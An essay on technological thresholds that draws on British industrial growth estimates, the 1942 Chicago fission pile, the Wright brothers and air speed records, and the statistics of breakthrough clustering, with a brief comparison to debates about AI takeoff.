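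Guns, sewing machines and bicycles have little in common as products, but making them takes the same few operations, such as turning, drilling, milling and grinding. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. A specialist toolmaker could therefore solve a problem for one industry and sell the solution to the others. In the 1860s, Brown & Sharpe developed a universal milling machine to cut the spiral grooves in drills that a musket manufacturer needed. The machine was also useful for a wide range of metal parts, and makers of sewing machines and other products bought it. Later industries, including car manufacturing, could start with tools and skilled workers that earlier ones had developed.

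In this account, old solutions make new ones easier to find, which raises φ in the idea production function. The account also implies a market-size threshold, because toolmaking becomes a separate trade only when enough industries need the same tools. Rosenberg's evidence consists of case histories, though, and doesn't give a value for φ. It comes mostly from America after 1840, so it can help explain why industrial growth continued but not why it began in Britain.

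### How much steam contributed

In 1845, Friedrich Engels traced the industrial revolution to the steam engine and cotton machinery, and a century later the historian T. S. Ashton still gave steam a central place. Nuvolari (2004) cites both in *The Making of Steam Power Technology* as examples of the traditional view. Crafts tested that view by calculating how much steam added to the growth of output per worker.

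| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower | Annual cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (1910) |

Steam power in Britain grew between 4% and 7% a year in every interval measured over almost 150 years. It did not match water power until 1830, more than half a century after Watt's engine, when steam engines still made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. With railways included, the contribution reached 0.38 points in 1850–70 and then fell to 0.21. His *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2002) cites the historian Nick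 von Tunzelmann's estimate that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

Steam at first barely affected the national totals, like the small, fast-growing sectors in Hanson's account. But by 1800 it was already growing about as fast as it would over the next century.

These estimates count cheaper power and investment in engines and railways, but leave out steam's effects on other industries. This is a serious omission because steam's importance may lie in those effects. Crafts argues that these spillovers were negligible before 1850, since inventors had designed all the major textile machines for other sources of power, and that they may have been much larger afterwards. Including them would therefore increase steam's estimated contribution and date its main effect later.

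Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* argues that demand for heat drove England's switch from wood to coal, which overtook firewood in the early 17th century. Coal use grew about 1.7% a year from 1560 to 1800. The feedback loop between coal and steam engines came late in this history and sped up an industry that was already growing.

### Testing for a sudden rise

In 1962 the economists Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates that supported the idea of a sudden takeoff. They found that after 1785 output per head grew at more than three times its average rate earlier in the century. Charles Feinstein later found a similar surge in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and capital don't account for. It grew 0.2% a year before 1800, 1.3% in 1801–30 and 0.8% in 1831–60.

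Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised these figures downward in the 1980s. In *British Industrialization Before 1841*, Harley found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates implied. Crafts's revised figures put annual total factor productivity growth at zero in 1760–80, 0.3% in 1780–1831 and 0.75% in 1831–73. In *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley (2003) calculates that output per head rose 29% between 1760 and 1831 on Crafts's figures, compared with 87% on Deane and Cole's.

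Estimates of the economy's size in the mid-19th century had barely changed, so slower growth meant that the economy had been larger to begin with. Wrigley points out that national output in 1760 must have been about 60% larger than Deane and Cole thought. Much of what historians had credited to the Industrial Revolution had therefore happened earlier. Cotton and iron did advance quickly, but most of the economy had changed little. Crafts still considers the modest growth in output per head a real achievement, because such fast population growth would have lowered living standards in earlier centuries.

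*When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) traces English productivity back to 1250 by comparing wages with population. As in Kremer's model, more workers on the same land mean lower wages unless productivity rises. After the Black Death, the population shrank and wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had improved in between, the same number of people would have earned more. During the 17th century, wages and population began to rise together, which suggests that productivity had started to grow.

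Bouscasse and colleagues' best estimate is that productivity growth was zero until about 1600, then 2% a decade until 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810. The start date is somewhat uncertain. In the simplest version of their model, there is a 60% probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680. The 1810 date is even weaker evidence of when growth sped up, because they chose it in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution and didn't estimate it from the data. In a 2023 draft, they had put the speed-up at about 1770, with growth of 3% a decade before it and 6% after.

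The size of the quickening depends heavily on how the model treats land:

| Model | Productivity growth per decade, 1600 to about 1800 | From about 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added, importance of land fixed | 3% | 16% |
| Importance of land falls after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

Before coal, most energy came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which needed land. By 1850 England and Wales used more than ten times as much energy as in 1700, and nearly all of the increase came from coal. In the preferred model, a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before 1760 but only by 0.29% in 1860. That model treats the declining importance of land as a change in the structure of the economy, while the simpler models treat it as productivity growth.

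The figures don't support a sharp threshold in productivity around 1785. The end of the dependence on land is a better candidate, though it took about a century. It also affects the population loop described earlier. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates when the returns to research, r, exceed land's share of output. If the estimates above are used for that share, the value r had to exceed fell from 0.54 to 0.29, so the same r could have gone from too low to high enough. But the loop also needs population to respond to income, and Bouscasse and colleagues find that it responded very slowly. After a plague, the English population would have taken more than a century to recover half its losses.

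Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, find a similar pattern in output data. Output per person had no trend growth before the 1660s, and growth then accelerated twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after. This fits a series of steps, as in Hanson's eras, better than a single takeoff, although evidence from one country can't settle the question for the world.

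### High wages and cheap coal

Earlier economies had also grown for a time. Bouscasse and colleagues mention ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch golden age, all of which eventually stalled. Explanations of the Industrial Revolution therefore have to account for why British growth continued.

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the famous machines were worth inventing in Britain because wages there were high and coal was cheap. For example, a machine that costs 75 shillings a year to own and run, and saves 100 days of work, would pay at a wage of one shilling a day but not at sixpence, when the labour saved is worth only 50 shillings. On this view, the threshold is the point at which a machine becomes worth using, which depends on prices as well as technology. Britain crossed it first, and British firms then improved the machines through use until they also paid in countries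 with lower wages and more expensive fuel.

The Netherlands offers some support for Allen's explanation. By Wrigley's account, the Dutch led Europe in income and urbanisation, and England probably stayed behind them until well into the 18th century. Yet the Dutch economy made little progress in that century, as Allen's explanation would predict for a country with high wages but no large coal industry.

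The steam engine fits Allen's explanation less well. Cheap coal made the first engines viable, but it also reduced the incentive to save fuel. High-pressure engines first succeeded in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, while the cost of steam power in Manchester hardly fell between 1800 and the late 1830s. Inventors in both places responded to prices, as Allen's reasoning predicts, but some of the most important improvements came from Cornwall, which lacked the cheap coal central to his explanation.

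Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that women who spun by hand, whose work the spinning jenny replaced, earned very little. If so, high wages can't be why inventors mechanised spinning. Cheap coal can't be the reason either, since early textile machines didn't run on steam. Timing is a smaller problem for Allen's account. Productivity growth began about 1600, long before these machines, but his account starts from that growth and uses it to explain the high wages of the 18th century.

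### Useful knowledge

Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, puts more weight on what people knew and how easily they could learn from one another. Craftsmen had long used methods without knowing why they worked. They could improve these methods by trial and error, but the improvements tended to run out. In the 17th and 18th centuries, scientific societies, printed manuals and letters connected people who studied nature with people who made things. An inventor who understood why a method worked had a better idea of what to try next.

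In terms of the idea production function, Mokyr argues that φ rose. The threshold would be the point at which existing knowledge helped the search for new knowledge enough to stop growth from fading. Nobody at the time could have seen this in output figures, because an economy just past the threshold would have looked much like an earlier one in a temporary boom.

The history of steam gives the argument mixed support. Engineers had improved the engine for well over a century before the theory of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel, so they made much of the progress without the science. But Crafts attributes steam's long delay partly to this lack of understanding, and says that engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when the theory was available. Steam's largest contribution to national productivity came in the following two decades.

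Cultural explanations are hard to test against the dates. Growth began around 1600, before the Royal Society (1660) and Newton's *Principia* (1687), though printing and rising literacy came early enough to have contributed. Bouscasse and colleagues find the timing reasonably consistent with cultural explanations but note that it isn't clear what dates those explanations predict. That vagueness makes Mokyr's account harder to refute than Allen's, which depends on wages and prices that historians can check.

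France is another difficulty, because its scholars read many of the same books and did science at least as good as Britain's. Mokyr answers that Britain had more skilled mechanics and ironworkers, people like Wilkinson who could build what others had only designed.

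## Nuclear fission, 1938 to 1945

Fission is an unusually clear case of a small change in causes producing a very large change in effects, because its threshold is exact and measurable. A chain reaction sustains itself when each fission causes, on average, at least one more, and by the end of 1942 physicists had measured values both below and above one. By comparison, historians can date the start of British productivity growth only to within several decades.

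### The multiplication factor

A neutron that strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium, can split it in two, a process called fission. Each fission releases energy and, on average, about 2.4 new neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Most of them do not. Some escape through the surface of the material, and others are absorbed by impurities or by uranium-238, the common form, which rarely splits. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes after these losses.

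The table starts with 1,000 fissions and follows them through later generations.

| Generation | Fissions if k = 0.99 | Fissions if k = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 366 | 2,705 |
| 500 | 7 | 145,000 |
| 1,000 | under 1 | 21 million |
| 2,000 | under 1 | 440 billion |

The two materials differ by only 2% in k. Growth in the right-hand column can't continue forever. Eventually the fuel runs low, heat pushes the material apart, or somebody inserts a neutron absorber, and any of these can bring k back to 1 or below.

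Uranium also emits a few neutrons even when nothing strikes it, so new chains keep starting. If k is below 1, every chain dies out and the number of neutrons settles at a steady level. Each stray neutron leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1−k) neutrons. That total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. At k = 1 the sum grows without limit, so there is no steady level.

The neutron count rises tenfold as k goes from 0.9 to 0.99, and tenfold again as k goes from 0.99 to 0.999. The reciprocal of the count is much more informative because it is proportional to 1−k, so it falls towards zero as k approaches the threshold.

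### From Szilard's idea to a material that could work

According to the McCombs School of Business' *Happy Accidents* (2025), the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction at a London traffic light in 1933, after a leading nuclear physicist had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". The physicist was Ernest Rutherford, who had deemed the feat impossible, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*. Szilard reasoned that if one neutron could make a nucleus release two, the process might sustain itself. He applied for a patent the next year, but didn't know which element would behave this way.

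The following history comes mostly from *The First Reactor* (1982), a U.S. Department of Energy pamphlet based on participants' accounts. In 1934 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and split it without realising it. Late in 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split, and calculated that each fission released about 200 million electron volts, millions of times more than a chemical reaction. By April 1939, two groups at Columbia University had published evidence that fission also released extra neutrons. Fermi, Szilard and a few colleagues then agreed privately to delay further publications because they feared helping Nazi Germany.

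The physicists still needed a material in which enough neutrons survived. They placed lumps of uranium in graphite, a structure they called a pile. The graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. An infinitely large pile would lose no neutrons through its surface, so its k would depend only on its materials. If that value is below 1, no pile of those materials can sustain a chain reaction, whatever its size. The physicists could determine the value using a pile much too small to sustain a chain reaction, by measuring how quickly the density of neutrons fell with distance from a neutron source.

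| Test pile | k for a pile of infinite size |
|---|---|
| Columbia, September 1941: uranium oxide in iron cans | 0.87 |
| Columbia, early 1942: oxide without the cans | 0.918 |
| Chicago, 1942: oxide in commercial graphite | 1.032 |
| Chicago, 1942: oxide in purer graphite | 1.039 |
| Chicago, 1942: uranium metal in the purest graphite | 1.07 |

Each of these changes looks minor. The iron cans absorbed neutrons, so the team stopped using them. Traces of boron in graphite also absorbed neutrons, so a manufacturer learned to remove them. German physicists tested graphite without allowing for such impurities, concluded that it wouldn't work, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce and expensive. A difference of a few percent in k determined whether graphite seemed usable in a reactor.

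### The Chicago pile

Once the materials were good enough, the remaining question was the pile's size, since a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. In November 1942, Fermi's team began stacking graphite and uranium in a squash court under the stands of a Chicago football stadium. Each layer raised k slightly. Fermi's report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), records how the neutron count rose.

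| Layers stacked | Neutron count at the centre (per minute) | Countdown figure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no steady level | – |

The countdown figure is the square of the pile's effective radius, divided by the count. It works like the reciprocal described above but corrects for the higher counts that a larger pile gives anyway, and it reaches zero when k reaches 1.

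These readings are a good test of extrapolation. Suppose a forecaster at layer 36 had assumed that the count would keep growing by the same percentage per layer as it had since layer 25. The forecast for layer 54 would have been about 3,100, a quarter of the actual count, and it would not have indicated that the steady level would soon disappear. A straight line through the countdown figures for layers 25 and 36 does predict a threshold, but several layers too early, because it reaches zero at about layer 50. A line through the figures for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at about layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point.

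Calculations made before construction were less exact. The team planned a full sphere and hung a balloon-cloth tent around the pile in case they had to pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons, but they needed neither the full sphere nor the tent. Fermi later concluded that measurements on the small test piles had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004. With all the neutron-absorbing cadmium rods out, the finished pile had a k of only about 1.0006, so the error was at least five times the margin by which the pile passed the threshold. The physicists knew months ahead that a pile of roughly this size should work, but they needed daily measurements to find the layer at which it would reach the threshold.

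On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team pulled out the last control rod in steps. At each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. In the afternoon they pulled the rod out another foot, and the count kept climbing. The growth was exponential rather than hyperbolic, with the count doubling about once a minute until the team inserted the safety rods, when the pile was producing about half a watt.

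With k at 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so one generation lasted about a twentieth of a second on average. Generations were this long because a small percentage of the neutrons emerge well after the fission that produces them, some of them minutes later, and the pile could not sustain the reaction without these delayed neutrons. If k had been high enough for the immediate neutrons to sustain the reaction alone, growth would have been far faster. When k was closer to 1, growth was even slower. With one of the rods a centimetre from its critical position, the neutron count took about four hours to change substantially. Crossing k = 1 therefore determined whether the reaction would grow, while the margin above 1 and the length of each generation determined how fast.

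### Insiders and outsiders

The people in the squash court had expected the experiment to succeed. A year earlier, the physicist Eugene Wigner had bought a bottle of Chianti to celebrate it. The day before the experiment, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had authorised the design and construction of a $350 million plant at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium in much larger reactors. OSTI's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, part of an official history of the project, notes that critical questions about the basic design of those reactors were still open. But James Conant, a senior science official, remained sceptical that piles were the quickest way to a bomb.

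Almost nobody else knew. Laura Fermi gave a party for her husband's colleagues that December, and guest after guest congratulated him without telling her why. She found out in August 1945, when he brought home an advance copy of the government's account of the project. By then the United States had tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico and dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Anyone who had seen the countdown figures could have predicted to within a few days when the reactor would work. The public had seen no published progress since soon after the discovery of fission, and learned of the result when a bomb destroyed a city. Most of that difference was due to secrecy, so the public's surprise is weak evidence of how abruptly the physics behaves.

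### What made the bomb sudden

A reactor holds k very close to 1, while a bomb needs k well above 1 and almost no delay between generations. Suppose k is 2 and the chain begins with a single fission. After 80 generations it has split nearly half a kilogram of uranium and released as much energy as about 9,000 tonnes of TNT. About 99.9% of that energy comes from the last ten generations. The explosion then blows the material apart, so more neutrons escape and k falls below 1.

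A self-sustaining chain reaction can't happen below a certain quantity of material, the critical mass. But physics may not be the only reason the bomb arrived suddenly. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts (2022) suggests that the first version of a new technology is almost always too poor to be useful, and calls the atomic bomb the clearest exception he knows. He attributes this to wartime pressure. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

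One commenter objected that physics alone settles the matter. Building a weak test bomb first would have been pointless, because the hard part was getting enough uranium or plutonium, and anyone who had enough could make a devastating explosion. The Hiroshima bomb was a crude prototype, heavy and wasteful, but still far more powerful than any conventional bomb.

In reply, Korzekwa conceded that he might have understated how much of the progress came from scaling up uranium and plutonium production. But he disagreed that the energy released above the critical mass entirely explained the bomb's suddenness. He argued that an easier first device would have been too large and heavy to deliver, and that the engineers skipped that stage because enriched uranium was so expensive, with roughly a billion dollars' worth in the Hiroshima bomb. He compared the bomb with the laser, whose basic physical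 advantage over earlier lights was at least as great. The first laser was about as simple as the Hiroshima bomb and wasn't very useful, but experimenting with lasers was cheap, so nobody had to get the first one right.

The commenter is right that physics explains why nuclear explosives are so much more powerful than chemical ones, and why there was no series of slightly better bombs in between, but it doesn't explain when the jump happened. Uranium had the same properties in 1900, and turning it into a few bombs took years of spending on a project that cost $2 billion in total. If several countries had openly accumulated the same material over twenty years, the first explosion would have been just as large but far less surprising. The size of the jump also depends on the measure, since the early bombs delivered roughly as much explosive power per dollar as conventional ones.

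The commenter also argued that atomic masses would have been more useful to a forecaster in the early twentieth century than any trend in explosives. The forecaster could have used them to calculate how much energy was there, but not to determine whether anyone could release it, because that depended on the extra neutrons, which nobody measured until 1939. Rutherford, who knew as much about atomic nuclei as anyone alive, guessed wrong about whether the energy could be released.

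### The comparison with AI

In If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use fission to argue that steady AI progress needn't have steady consequences. A series of modest improvements might eventually let AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. They consider such a takeoff fairly likely, though their wider case that superhuman AI would be fatal doesn't depend on it. In their view, it mainly affects timing, because people who wait until AI is slightly better than humans at everything may have very little time left to respond.

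The Chicago readings support the first part of this argument. Fermi's team added similar layers at a regular pace, yet within a few layers the neutron count stopped levelling off and kept rising. So a smooth trend in computing power, spending or test scores doesn't establish that the effects will stay smooth.

Fission can't show whether AI research has a multiplier above 1. That depends on the returns to AI research, r, which have to be estimated from data on AI. Neutrons don't get less effective from one generation to the next while the fuel lasts, whereas research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Physicists also knew from theory which number mattered, and they could measure it safely on piles too small to run away. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody knows where the corresponding thresholds for AI lie, or how near they are. Evidence that AI systems already help to build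 their successors would show only that a feedback loop exists, not that it sustains itself. Fermi's group built about thirty test piles before the one that worked, and in all of them fissions caused further fissions but every chain died out.

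## Powered flight

Before 1903, people trying to build flying machines could not measure how far they were from the threshold, as Fermi's team could with its pile, and they disagreed about whether to start with engines or with gliding. On 17 December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright made the first controlled, powered flights, the longest of which covered 852 feet. Within two years they had made a 24-mile flight, and in 1919 an aircraft crossed the Atlantic without stopping. Speed records kept rising into the 1970s and then stopped rising.

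### What was missing before 1903

In *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wright and Wright describe 1885 to 1900 as a period of unprecedented activity that ended in discouragement. Hiram Maxim spent $100,000 on a flying machine and gave up. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash, as did Percy Pilcher, who had followed his methods. The public decided that flight was impossible and classed its supporters with inventors of perpetual motion machines.

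Powered flight required control as well as a light enough engine. In 1893 a machine weighing 8,000 pounds lifted itself off the ground but crashed because its crew couldn't balance or steer it. In a 1901 paper, Wilbur Wright divided the problem into wings, power and control, and judged that the first two were already partly solved. He treated control as the last missing component, writing that the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody solved it because all the other difficulties were minor.

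Lilienthal had balanced his gliders by shifting his body. The Wrights thought this could never work for a large machine, because the forces that upset it grow with wing area and wind speed while the pilot's weight stays the same. They twisted the wings instead, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The correcting force then came from the wind and grew with the disturbance. Twisting also slowed one wing and could turn the glider the wrong way, so they added a movable rudder.

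They also needed practice. Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. The Wrights planned to fly a glider like a kite, with a man on board, for hours at a time, but their gliders produced too little lift. According to NASA, the 1901 glider gave only a third of the lift they had predicted from Lilienthal's data. The prediction came from this equation:

L = k·V²·A·c

L is lift, V is the speed of the air, A is the wing area, c depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for air pressure. According to NASA, published values of k ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, and the Wrights had used 0.005. They worked out that it should be about 0.0033, very close to the modern value, which cut the predicted lift by a third. Wilbur Wright also blamed a wind gauge that read nearly 15% too high and a table value for c that was almost 50% too high. Together, the three corrections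 reduce the predicted lift to about a third of the original. Lilienthal's figures had been right for his own wings, but the Wrights' wings had a very different shape.

So a second component was missing, and Wilbur had underrated it. In late 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan at one end, and tested between 100 and 200 small steel wings. They studied about 30 of the best designs in detail, changing one feature at a time. In September and October 1902 their new glider made nearly 1,000 flights, some of more than 600 feet.

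The engine was the easier part. The Wrights asked manufacturers for one that gave 8 horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds, got no suitable offer, and built their own. It gave 12 horsepower, less than half of what they later thought an engine of that size should produce. According to American Heritage, Samuel Langley apparently had a better engine, but his flying machine failed for the last time nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights could manage with a mediocre engine partly because their propellers turned 66% of its power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's propellers, which would have needed 16 horsepower to do the same work.

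### From 852 feet to 24 miles

The 1903 machine flew four times before a gust of wind wrecked it. The brothers built new machines and moved to a cow pasture near Dayton. The dates and distances below come mostly from Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly*.

| Date | Longest flight so far |
|---|---|
| 17 December 1903 | 852 feet, in 59 seconds |
| 13 August 1904 | 1,304 feet |
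| 9 November 1904 | Nearly four laps of the field, in just over 5 minutes |
| 29 September 1905 | 12 miles |
| 3 October 1905 | 15 miles |
| 4 October 1905 | Nearly 21 miles, in 35 minutes |
| 5 October 1905 | Over 24 miles |

The Wright brothers' best distance grew about 150-fold in under 22 months, and much of that growth came in the last week. Until then, the aircraft had sometimes failed to level out after a tight turn. On 28 September 1905, Orville was sliding towards a thorn tree when he pointed the nose down to land, and the aircraft immediately began to level out. The brothers realised that the lower wing slowed in a tight turn until it lost lift, and that diving restored its speed. Wilbur flew 12 miles the next day.

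Control took four years longer than the 1901 paper might have led a reader to expect, and the Wrights also had to work out a theory of propellers. Wilbur knew the problem as well as anyone alive and still undercounted the missing components. Outsiders had even less information. Reporters lost interest after attending two failed demonstrations in May 1904, and the first published eyewitness account of a flight appeared in a beekeeping journal. The Wrights stopped flying from October 1905 until May 1908 while they built new machines and looked for buyers.

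### The Channel and the Atlantic

Louis Blériot became famous for flying across the English Channel on 25 July 1909, but he flew no further than the Wrights had flown over their pasture nearly four years earlier. By the end of 1909, the distance record was about 146 miles.

In May 1919 a US Navy flying boat crossed the Atlantic with stops on the way. The following month John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a converted First World War bomber. Their speed was 106 knots, compared with about 26 for the fastest liners. AI Impacts counted this as a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate of improvement in crossing speeds. Aircraft had been getting faster for more than a decade, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one could carry enough fuel for the crossing. The date at which aviation passed this threshold of usefulness therefore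 depended on the width of the ocean.

### Speed records and where they stopped

The table gives the official record for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power.

| End of year | Speed record (mph) | Average growth since the row above (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 68 | – |
| 1920 | 194 | 11.0 |
| 1930 | 358 | 6.3 |
| 1940 | 469 | 2.8 |
| 1950 | 671 | 3.6 |
| 1960 | 1,526 | 8.6 |
| 1970 | 2,070 | 3.1 |
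| 1980 | 2,193 | 0.6 |
| 2025 | 2,193 | 0 |

Growth in the air speed record slowed as propeller aircraft approached their limits, sped up again with jets, and then faded, as one would expect from a series of S-curves. The piston-engine record set in 1939 stood for 30 years. The current record dates from July 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane beat the record set in 1965 by a closely related aircraft, so progress had mostly ended by the mid-1960s.

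AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955 and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. (The second average includes a 310 mph jump in 1956 by a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, and is about 103 mph without it.) A forecaster extending the old trend from 1955 would have expected about 980 mph in 1965, less than half the actual record. One extending the new trend from 1965 would have expected about 10,000 mph by now. Within a decade of being made, the first forecast would have proved too low and the second too high.

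### Why aircraft stopped getting faster

Air drag on an aircraft grows with the square of its speed. Power is drag times speed, so at a given height and shape, doubling the speed takes eight times the power and four times the energy per mile. Flying higher, where the air is thinner, avoids some of this increase, but drag rises sharply near the speed of sound as shock waves form.

Heat is also a problem, because a moving aircraft warms the air it brings to a stop, and this warming too grows with the square of the speed. The air warms by about 36°C at 600 mph, but by about 480°C at the SR-71's record speed. Ordinary aluminium alloys would lose their strength at such temperatures, so the SR-71's builders made it mostly of titanium, which is expensive and hard to work.

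Faster flight is possible despite these costs. In 1967 an American rocket plane, the X-15, reached 4,519 mph with a pilot on board, but it doesn't count for the record in the table because another aircraft had to carry it up. Astral Codex Ten attributes the plateau to the last type of engine reaching its limit at about 3,500 km/h, combined with a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop a better one.

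Each doubling of an aircraft's speed saves travellers half as much time as the one before and burns far more fuel, so the economic case for flying faster weakens. A journey of 3,450 miles, roughly New York to London, takes 23 hours at 150 mph. Doubling the speed to 300 mph saves 11.5 hours, doubling it again saves just under six, and a third doubling, to 1,200 mph, saves just under three. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of their sonic booms, which left fewer routes for fast airliners and reduced demand further.

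Airline passengers can no longer fly as fast as they once did. Concorde, a supersonic airliner retired in 2003, once flew from New York to London in 2 hours 53 minutes. AirlineRatings' *British Airways 747 sets New York-London subsonic record* reports that a 2020 flight took 4 hours 56 minutes with help from a storm's tailwind.

### Korzekwa's patterns

Korzekwa looked for patterns in the history of flight, lasers, telegraph cables, penicillin and other major inventions. He claims that first versions are almost always close to useless, and suggests that they then improve quickly and that lesser-known advances usually come before the famous one. He hasn't tested these patterns rigorously, and he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of his claims is mostly wrong. His examples also come mainly from a list of suspected jumps, which favours inventions with a clear first version.

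The 1903 aircraft fits the idea of a useless first version. Its longest flight lasted under a minute and, as American Heritage notes, it couldn't make a turn. Alcock and Brown's flight also fits, since they crash-landed. According to Korzekwa, this happens because people racing to be first improve the one feature they need and sacrifice the rest. To get a bomber across an ocean, for example, they maximise its range and give up its bombs. But the pattern depends on what counts as the first version. Invention & Technology treats the 1903 machine as a rough draft and the 1905 one as the first finished airplane. Pilots could launch, steer and land the 1905 machine at will, so if it counts as the first version, the first version wasn't useless. In 1908 the Wrights used the same machine, with a larger engine and a second seat, to test whether they could meet a US government contract.

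How quickly flight improved depends on the measure. Flight distance grew 150-fold between 1903 and 1905, but speed through the air rose by less than a quarter, from about 31 to 38 mph. Korzekwa calculates that the average speed of an Atlantic crossing doubled over about 300 years under sail, then in about 50 years under steam, and then twice in less than 40 years by air. These figures support his view over the long run. But in the first two decades after 1919, the record crossing speed rose from 106 to 174 knots, or 2.6% a year, which was faster than the 1.4% a year of the steamship era but too slow to call a takeoff.

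The claim about lesser-known advances fits every date. The 1902 glider came before the 1903 flights, the Wrights' long flights of 1905 came before the Channel crossing, and steamships had cut Atlantic crossing times by a factor of four in the century or so around the first transatlantic flight. But the claim may fit too easily, since Korzekwa concedes that he has no clear cutoff for what counts as a preceding advance. He also concedes that technology in general was accelerating for most of the period, which might explain the whole pattern. The claim would also have been little use to a forecaster in 1900, who would have seen mostly crashes and abandoned projects.

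He adds that experts tend to disagree about what will work until somebody demonstrates it. In aviation, recognised authorities disagreed by 50% even about the pressure of wind on a flat plate.

If AI follows these patterns, Korzekwa expects important new capabilities to appear first in systems that perform poorly, then improve very quickly into more valuable or dangerous ones. A multi-billion-dollar state project might skip the poor stage, as the Manhattan Project did. The Wrights' aircraft supports the expectation of a poor start followed by fast improvement, but people had to invent each improvement, as they did with steam engines, so the case provides little evidence about machines that improve themselves.

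The commenter who disputed Korzekwa's account of the bomb rejected the whole method. He argued that anyone who can choose the technology, the period and the measure can find whatever pattern they like, and that any curve looks smooth if examined closely enough. For example, one person can cite the Wrights to show that experts are too sceptical, and another can reply that flying cars never became common.

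Flight strongly supports this objection. The speed of Atlantic crossings jumped by 351 years' worth of progress in 1919. Airspeed records show no jump that year, and their only jump of more than ten years was one of 19 years in 1956. Alcock and Brown's bomber flew at about 122 mph, when the fastest aircraft were already flying at more than 160. But the choice of measure isn't always arbitrary. Somebody who wanted to know when aircraft would replace ocean liners had a good reason to look at range and crossing times, and could have picked them before seeing the results.

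The commenter again proposed using physics instead, in this case how air flows around a wing. A forecaster in 1900 would have had to rely on the tables that led the Wrights to expect three times the lift they got. Physics was a better guide to the difficulties of high speed, since drag and heating follow known laws. But the X-15 flew at twice the speed where the official record stopped rising, so physics alone would not have predicted the plateau. A forecaster would also have had to know how little people would pay to save another three hours.

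## Whether breakthroughs come in clusters

Each case so far covers one technology. Progress across many fields could also speed up if breakthroughs tended to cluster, and several economists have claimed that they do. Testing this claim requires knowing how much clustering would happen by chance.

### What chance alone produces

Suppose breakthroughs arrive independently of one another, at an average of two a decade that never changes. The probability of exactly k breakthroughs in a given decade is then

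P(k) = e^(−μ)·μ^k / k!

where μ is the average, here 2. This is the Poisson distribution.

| Breakthroughs in a decade | Probability | Expected number of such decades in 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 5.4 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 1.8 |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 1.1 |

A given decade has only about a 5% chance of five or more breakthroughs, so a historian who studied only a decade with that many might think that something had changed. But the chance of at least one such decade in twenty is about 66%. Even if breakthroughs came at random, two centuries would probably include a golden age and a couple of barren decades, and a historian could find plausible causes for all of them. Clusters are even easier to find if the ten years can start at any date.

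The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so statisticians look for clustering by checking whether the variance is larger than the mean, which they call overdispersion. But a change in the average rate also produces overdispersion. If breakthroughs follow a Poisson distribution averaging one per decade in half the decades and three in the other half, the overall mean is 2 but the variance is 3. A test for clusters therefore has to allow for any long-run trend.

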